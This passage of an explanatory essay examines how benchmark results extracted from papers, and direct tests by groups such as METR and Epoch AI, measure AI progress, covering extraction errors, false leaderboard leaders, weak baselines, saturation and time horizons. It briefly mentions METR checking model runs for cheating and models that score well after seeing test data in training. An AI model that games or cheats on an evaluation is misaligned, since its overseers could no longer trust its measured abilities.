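LEGOBench tests whether a program can order papers without extracting the scores first. In one set of tests, Singh and colleagues linked papers by citations, or by comparisons in results tables, and ranked them with PageRank, which favours items with many links from other well-linked items. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the correct order, was between about −0.2 and 0 in every test.

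The network of comparisons produced the lowest values, plausibly because its links tend to point to papers with weaker results. A paper that many others use as a baseline is usually older, and later methods have often beaten it.

In another test, language models had to rank papers from their titles alone, which is possible only if a model remembers the results. GPT-4 did best, ordering 51.93% of all pairs correctly. It left out or changed titles in most lists. For the complete lists, Kendall's tau was 0.10, which means 55% of pairs were in the correct order if there were no ties, (1 + tau) / 2, compared with 50% for random guessing.

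Models did little better when they could read passages from the papers and had to write out the leaderboard. GPT-4 found 25.24% of the methods, and only 17.14% of the methods it listed were correct. It is unclear how many of the scores were right, because Singh and colleagues define their score precision of 13.06% as a share of all listed methods but later describe it as a share of the correctly named ones. Under the definition, about three quarters of the correctly named methods had the right score, but under the later description only about one in eight did. They attribute the poor results to GROBID extracting tables badly and to a keyword search that missed relevant passages. Current models would probably read the papers much better than these 2023 models did, but no model can rank papers reliably from titles and citations.

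### Why one false score is enough

The state of the art is a maximum, so it depends on a single record. Suppose a leaderboard has 200 records, and each has a 1% chance of being falsely high, meaning that an error has lifted its score above the true best. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 records escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, so

P(at least one falsely high record) = 1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

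A database that is 99% accurate would therefore show the wrong leader 87% of the time. The chance of a false leader grows quickly with the length of the leaderboard. The average Papers with Code leaderboard in LEGOBench has six entries, and the longest, for image classification on ImageNet, has 863.

| Records on the leaderboard | 1% falsely high | 0.1% falsely high |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.6% |
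| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |
| 863 | 99.98% | 57.8% |

The most popular leaderboards are therefore the most likely to have a false leader. On a leaderboard with 200 records, the risk stays below 5% only if no more than about one record in 3,900 is falsely high.

The calculation rests on strong assumptions. Most extraction errors do not lift a score above the true best. A mid-ranked score with a misread digit usually stays mid-ranked, and some errors make a score too low. The errors that produce a false best score tend to come from wrong labels, such as a SQuAD 1.1 score filed under SQuAD 2.0 or an English result filed under German. For metrics where lower is better, falsely low scores cause the same problem.

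Errors are also correlated, because one misread heading can affect a whole table. If the 200 records came from 20 tables of ten, and each table had a 1% chance of being entirely wrong, the risk would fall from 87% to 18%. But a misread table would put several false records in the top places together, which makes them look more credible.

Missing records are much less harmful than incorrect ones at the same rate. If a system misses 1% of records at random, the chance that it misses the best one is 1%. Ritzert measured a recall of 63.9% for the graph-learning pipeline, which would raise that chance to 36%, although the system may still find the result in a later paper that copies it as a baseline.

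Even with the pipeline's precision of 99.2%, the leaderboard could also show false leaders. It has 27,723 results on 111 datasets, or about 250 per dataset, so an average of two results per dataset would be wrong. If one in ten of these beat the true best, about 20 datasets (18%) would show a false leader. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and the precision is also uncertain.

Random variation can also decide which method ranks first, even when every score is extracted correctly. Many methods score slightly differently each time they are trained, and lucky runs are more likely to reach the top of a long list. In his analyses, Ritzert treats two methods as tied if a statistical test cannot distinguish their averages, and splits first place between them. The test needs the number of runs behind each average, which he had a language model extract. Where papers did not give the number, he assumed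 four. About one in five recent graph-learning papers report no standard deviations, and if neither result has one, he counts any difference as real.

### Checks before and after publication

To keep out incompatible results, the graph-learning leaderboard requires each record to have the right metric, checks for suspicious outliers, and applies rules for typical mistakes. Ritzert can also exclude results by hand. He writes that these checks avoid most incompatible results, but he gives no figures for the individual rules.

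An outlier rule catches large errors best. If the best F1 on SQuAD 2.0 is 89.4, a new record of 94.6 stands out, and a person who opens the paper will find that the score is for SQuAD 1.1. The rule would miss a record that credits BART with RoBERTa's 89.4, because that score is plausible. It would also flag real advances, such as BART's perplexity on ConvAI2, which was correct and about a third lower than the previous best. The rule should therefore send records to a person instead of deleting them.

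Links to the source help people check results faster. The graph-learning site lists the source of each result, and each paper has a page that shows its results beside the top three entries and two simple baselines. Ideally, each link would lead to the exact table and cell, since finding a number in a long paper takes longer than checking it.

A person can protect the top of a leaderboard by checking the first entry, removing it if it is false, and repeating until one is correct. In the example with 200 records and a 1% error rate, two records are falsely high on average, so this takes about three checks instead of 200. For 111 such leaderboards, that is about 333 checks, or less than six hours at one minute each, whereas checking all 27,723 results would take 462 hours. The rest of the ranking would still contain errors, and the check cannot recover a best result that the system never extracted.

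Singh and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately add false results to an openly edited site to favour a person or an organisation. Checking each record against its paper would catch invented entries, but not wrong numbers in the paper itself.

The Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of graph-learning datasets, still has a fully manual leaderboard, but Ritzert found that it lacked a few recent results that his pipeline had extracted.

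### The relaunch of Papers with Code

The relaunched Papers with Code depends on a single human checker. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, opened the site at a new address in mid-May 2026. He wrote on Hacker News that he was verifying the AI agents' results himself "for now".

The first papers included those on the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 language models and on RF-DETR, which finds objects in images. He also took results from existing leaderboards, such as one for speech recognition. Starting with well-known results is sensible for a new site because a few well-chosen papers can give the right leader on many leaderboards, and someone who knows the field will notice a wrong leader. However, the lower places stay mostly empty, and a strong result from a little-known paper will be missing until someone submits it.

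A week after the launch, Niels wrote that he was adding results gradually, starting with the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. He had also changed the leaderboards so that each can show several metrics, and object detection now lists speed in frames per second next to accuracy. A banner links a paper to its predecessor or follow-up, which helps readers see when a newer version of a model exists.

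Besides arXiv papers, the site accepts GitHub repositories, blog posts and papers from other preprint servers, and anyone can submit them. This lets the site cover models such as DeepSeek-V4, whose report is not on arXiv. It also makes checking harder, because a blog post has no LaTeX source to compare the numbers with, and its authors can change it at any time.

The main uncertainty is whether one person can keep up with checking new records. By the earlier rough estimate, the Computation and Language category alone would produce about 350 a day, which would take almost six hours to check at one minute each. If the site grows beyond well-known papers, Niels will need to find more reviewers or check only the records that reach the top of a leaderboard.

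## What extracted records can say about AI progress

Anyone with enough result records can plot the state of the art on a benchmark, meaning a fixed test that many researchers use, over time. The height of the curve at date t is the best score that anyone had published by then:

S(t) = the highest score in any paper published on or before t

A state-of-the-art curve shows the best score reported to date, which is the lowest score for error rates and similar metrics. The curve never gets worse, and papers that don't set a new record don't change it. For example, BART's F1 of 89.2 on SQuAD 2.0 would not change the curve, because RoBERTa had already reached 89.4.

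A state-of-the-art curve can rise because methods improve or because more teams try. Suppose that many teams train the same method and that their scores vary by chance around an average of 85.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of five scores would be about 85.6 on average, the best of 20 about 85.9 and the best of 100 about 86.3. The curve would rise by 0.7 points between the fifth paper and the hundredth without any improvement in the method. A single falsely high score can also raise the curve until a higher score replaces it, because a maximum depends on one entry.

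### Weak baselines in graph learning

Ritzert used the 27,723 results in his graph-learning leaderboard to check how far reported gains in that field reflect real improvement. Authors who propose a method usually compare it with older ones, and a badly tuned older method makes the new one look better. He therefore looked for results that were worse than a value another paper had published for the same method on the same dataset.

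In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than an earlier value. Among individual results, 16.8% had a significantly better earlier value, and 24.8% had a significantly better value when later papers are included.

To see how much this matters, Ritzert calculated how far the better number would move the old method towards the state of the art:

gap closed = |value in the paper − best value elsewhere| / |value in the paper − state of the art|

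If one paper reports 70 for an old method, another reports 76 and the state of the art is 80, the better number closes 60% of the gap. The better number closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of cases. The share was 26.2% on citation network datasets and 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark. Part of the high figure comes from one of that benchmark's datasets, Peptides-struct. A simple GCN (the standard graph neural network) holds the record there, but the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a much worse score for it. An earlier study that Ritzert co-wrote found that such poor scores had exaggerated the gains from graph transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models.

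Out-of-date baselines were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark. Its hand-kept leaderboard lets authors look up the best known values.

These percentages depend on how Ritzert decides that two results differ. If both have a standard deviation, he uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is an average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of runs. If one paper reports 80.0 for a method and another reports 81.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 over four runs, then t is 2.83. This is above the 5% significance threshold of 2.45, so the difference counts as real. With standard deviations of 0.6, t would be 2.36, and the papers would count as agreeing.

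If only one result has a standard deviation, he treats the other as exact and checks whether it falls inside the 95% confidence interval of the first. When neither paper gives a standard deviation, he counts every difference as real, which probably inflates the figures. But when the number of runs is unknown, he assumes four, which more often hides real differences, because a paper that used ten runs has a more precise average than four runs would give.

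He does not correct for the number of comparisons, which matters more for papers than for single results. Even if a paper's baselines were as good as the earlier ones, each would have about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse. A paper with 20 baselines would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.975^20). Comparing each result with the best earlier value raises the chance further, since the best value may be a lucky run. The 16.8% for individual results is therefore a better guide than the 67.1% for papers, and it is far enough above 2.5% that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

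Methods with the same name may also differ in detail, so some of the gaps may be harmless. But the pipeline misses more than a third of results, so the comparison leaves out some better earlier values.

### Plain networks and old datasets

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network that uses the features of each node in a graph but not the links between nodes. If it does as well as a graph method, the links are not helping. Ritzert compared the best graph method in each paper with the best MLP result known today. In 57.3% of papers that report results on Cornell, a small dataset, that MLP result beat every other method in the paper.

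The same happened often on Texas, Wisconsin and Actor, and on some datasets whose nodes carry text, such as PubMed. The comparison is harsh on older papers, whose authors could not have known how well a carefully tuned MLP would do, but it is still a fair test of the datasets. A curve of best results on Cornell would mostly show how well people tune their models, and little about graph learning.

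Researchers continue to use Texas, Cornell and Squirrel, even though these datasets belong to a group with known faults, including small size and test data that overlap with the training data. Ritzert tracked five groups of benchmarks and found that this group was the second most popular in 2025, appearing in 42.4% of the conference papers that used any of the five. Use of another old collection, from TU Dortmund, had declined.

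The records also provide evidence on a long-running dispute over whether graph transformers have overtaken message-passing networks such as GCN, in which each node collects information from its neighbours. On datasets with results from at least five papers, message-passing networks held 47.2% of first places and transformers 39.1%, with ties shared. Message-passing networks led on tasks about single nodes (52.8% to 30.0%), while transformers led on tasks about whole graphs (49.6% to 43.0%). The overall balance had barely changed in two years. No single paper could have settled this, because each tests only a few datasets.

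### Chain-of-thought prompting in 1,737 papers

Park and colleagues used LLMEvalDB, their collection of 18,127 records on GPT-4 and three other models, to study prompts. Chain-of-thought prompts instruct a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Many papers had tested them, and a manual review by Sprague and colleagues (2024) had concluded that they help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

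The team used LLMEvalDB to repeat that review with little manual work. They paired results from the same table that had the same model, dataset, metric and number of worked examples, one with chain-of-thought and the other with a standard prompt. The only manual step was deciding which prompt names meant chain-of-thought. The next table gives the average gain from chain-of-thought, in points, for six of the 11 task types.

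| Type of task | Gain, all papers | Gain, peer-reviewed papers | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.61 | 13.53 | Both |
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 8.85 | 9.13 | Both |
| Commonsense reasoning | 5.41 | 5.61 | Neither |
| Questions about a given text | 2.45 | 0.28 | All papers only |
| Questions that combine several facts | 2.05 | 1.21 | All papers only |
| Text classification | 1.01 | 0.27 | Neither |

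The significance threshold was set at p = 0.00227 to allow for the number of tests. Only mathematics and symbolic tasks passed it in both sets of papers, which agrees with the manual review.

The team also found that adding worked examples to a chain-of-thought prompt raised scores by a median of 3.0 points. Examples helped standard prompts about as much, so chain-of-thought's median lead across all tasks was small, at 0.9 points with examples and 1.3 without. Examples helped most with coding and tasks involving images or sound, and much less with mathematics. Where chain-of-thought lowered the score, the most common characteristic of the dataset was that it required expert knowledge (31.6% of cases).

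This design takes each pair from one group of authors working under one set of conditions, so differences between papers mostly cancel out. It cannot correct for authors who report only the comparisons that worked. Park and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses that still need testing.

The collection is also skewed toward GPT-4, which accounts for 69% of the records, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro together account for 6%. Half of the records lack the number of worked examples, and 30% lack the prompting method, mostly because the papers omit them. The team left out the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length without a special prompt, because few papers had tested them yet. Such models have since become standard, so the findings mainly describe outdated models.

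### Benchmark histories from Papers with Code

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied all the computer vision and language benchmarks in Papers with Code. The data covered 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks, with results up to mid-2021. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to plot a trend.

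One study used a neural network to sort 1,079 score curves by shape, using benchmarks with at least five records over a year or more. It found that 460 curves rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump. A flat curve has at least three possible causes: the benchmark has reached its ceiling, methods have stalled, or researchers have lost interest. Scores alone can't distinguish these causes, although a lack of new entries suggests that researchers have lost interest.

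To draw many benchmarks on one map, the team expressed each new record as a share of the total rise:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

If the records on a benchmark are 70, 80 and 85, the two steps have r values of 0.67 and 0.33, which are their shares of the total gain. The values for any benchmark add up to 1, so the map shows when progress happened but not how much there was. A benchmark that rose by one point looks as dramatic as one that rose by 50.

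Ott and colleagues also estimated how complete the site was. They read 365 papers chosen at random from the 7,595 connected with 20 datasets. Of these, 14 had set a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers in total. Papers with Code listed 95, about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share listed could be from a fifth to a half. If the missing records are spread evenly, the curves may keep their shapes, but the dates of individual jumps will often be late.

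Some of their recommendations have held up better than others. They advised benchmark creators to set up leaderboards on Papers with Code, which closed three years later. They also suggested combining many small tests to delay saturation, and gave BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, as an extreme example. Four years later, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had to leave BIG-Bench out of their study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, because it lacked up-to-date results, although its harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard, could still distinguish between the best models.

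### Benchmarks that stop separating models

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and judged 29 of them saturated, meaning that the scores of the top five models are too close together to rank them reliably. To measure this, they first estimate the uncertainty of a score s on a test with n questions:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

They then divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the combined uncertainty and convert the result R to an index between 0 and 1:

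R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the first- and fifth-ranked models score 90% and 89%. Then R is 0.23 and the index is 0.95, which is very high.

The team divided by √n, instead of the n in the usual formula for a score's uncertainty, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. With n, R would be 2.31 in the same example and the index 0.005, which is in the lowest category. When the team tested the switch to n, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks stayed similar. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is more reliable.

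Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, although the team describes age as one of the strongest predictors of saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the formula gives them lower uncertainty.

Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Whatever the reason, the curve goes flat and gives a tracker no information about later progress in AI.

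### Leaked tests and unmatched settings

A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers and unclear questions as well as leaked test data. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, can be too low or too high. OpenAI reported that some of the benchmark's checks reject correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training.

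Keeping the test data secret is the usual defence. The team found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against the practice.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, began checking benchmarks directly in the autumn of 2026, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results for eight more benchmarks in the same publication. One passed, three were flawed, and four had published too little information to be judged. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. Extracted records do not show these flaws either, because they contain only the task, dataset, metric and score.

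Differences in settings are easier to correct for, but doing so limits which results can be compared. The same benchmark often has several leaderboards, each with its own scoring rules. Park and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only results from the same table, but this discards every record that has no match in the same table. It also cannot rank two models that no paper tested side by side, and ranking such models is the main purpose of a leaderboard.

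### Scores that authors leave out or publish elsewhere

Authors filter results when they choose which benchmarks, baselines and runs to print. Timmer and colleagues warn in their position paper that extraction systems add a second filter when they keep only each paper's best result, which removes negative results. Extracting every row, as MetaLead does, avoids only the second filter. The graph-learning records give a rough idea of the size of the first filter, because they show how often authors print a weak number for a competing method when a better one exists. They cannot show how often authors tried a benchmark, did badly on it and left it out.

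The companies that build the strongest models publish many of their results outside arXiv, in release posts and model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests). Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 such documents and technical reports from January 2022 to November 2025. A tracker that covers only arXiv can pick up some of these scores when other researchers quote them, but usually late and without the original test settings.

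Some of the most informative data on AI progress never appear in papers as benchmark scores, so extracted records miss them. One example is Anthropic's own benchmark index, which no collection of papers would have contained. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated from that index that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, but cautioned that the cause was uncertain.

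Trackers can widen their sources, and the relaunched Papers with Code already accepts blog posts. This would fill in the missing scores but would not fix selective reporting, because companies choose which results to put in a release post as freely as authors choose which to put in a table.

### Running the models directly

Alternatively, one organisation can give many models the same test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm whose leaderboard Ritzert cites as an example for language models, tests models itself and compares their scores, prices and speeds.

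Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models over time. This lessens saturation, because harder tests can extend the scale after older ones stop separating the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, by GPT-6 Astra.

The index now also estimates how certain a ranking is, whereas a leaderboard of published scores would just list one model above another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change of method that made this possible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

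METR measures models against human working time. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. They time skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, then have models attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve of this form to each model's results:

P(success on a task that takes people time t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

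The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are rapidly getting better at AI research and development and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons had been doubling about every four months, or eightfold per year, and the update shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR (2026) noted in January that the doubling time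 from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year.

Testing AI systems directly is slow and covers few of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, followed by checks for cheating. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the best models.

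### How far to trust the time horizons

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

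Long tasks are the weak point because people's times on them are expensive to collect. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Direct tests can saturate too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take more than a year to go from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR added longer tasks in its November update partly for this reason.

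Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions how well METR's trend reflects real work by comparing an extrapolation of it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is expected, since METR states that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that its human times are for people new to the project. The comparison also uses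 an extrapolation, not horizons that METR measured.

The November tests included some work that is hard to check automatically. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics, and Mantell and Stewart report that the models cannot yet automate that work.

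### Which method suits which question

Direct testing follows a few dozen general models closely, while extracted records cover thousands of specialised methods that no testing organisation will ever run.

| Question | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which general model is the most capable now? | Direct tests | All models get the same tasks, including models with no paper |
| How fast are the leading models improving? | Direct tests | Harder tasks can replace saturated ones, and human time gives the scale a meaning |
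| Which method leads on a specialised dataset? | Extracted records | Ritzert covers 111 graph datasets, which general tests ignore |
| Do authors compare their methods fairly? | Extracted records | The answer requires many papers' scores for the same method |
| Does a technique such as chain-of-thought usually help? | Extracted records, in pairs from one table | Hundreds of teams have already run the experiment |
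| Which problems are researchers working on? | Extracted records | Publication dates show when interest in a benchmark starts and ends |
| How useful are models in real work? | Neither alone | Published scores and most direct tests use tidy, checkable tasks |

The speed of progress is the hardest thing to infer from published scores, because equal point gains can represent different amounts of improvement. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while a rise from 50% to 55% cuts them by a tenth. Progress may therefore have been very different on two leaderboards that each gained five points last year, and averaging their gains would not give a meaningful rate.
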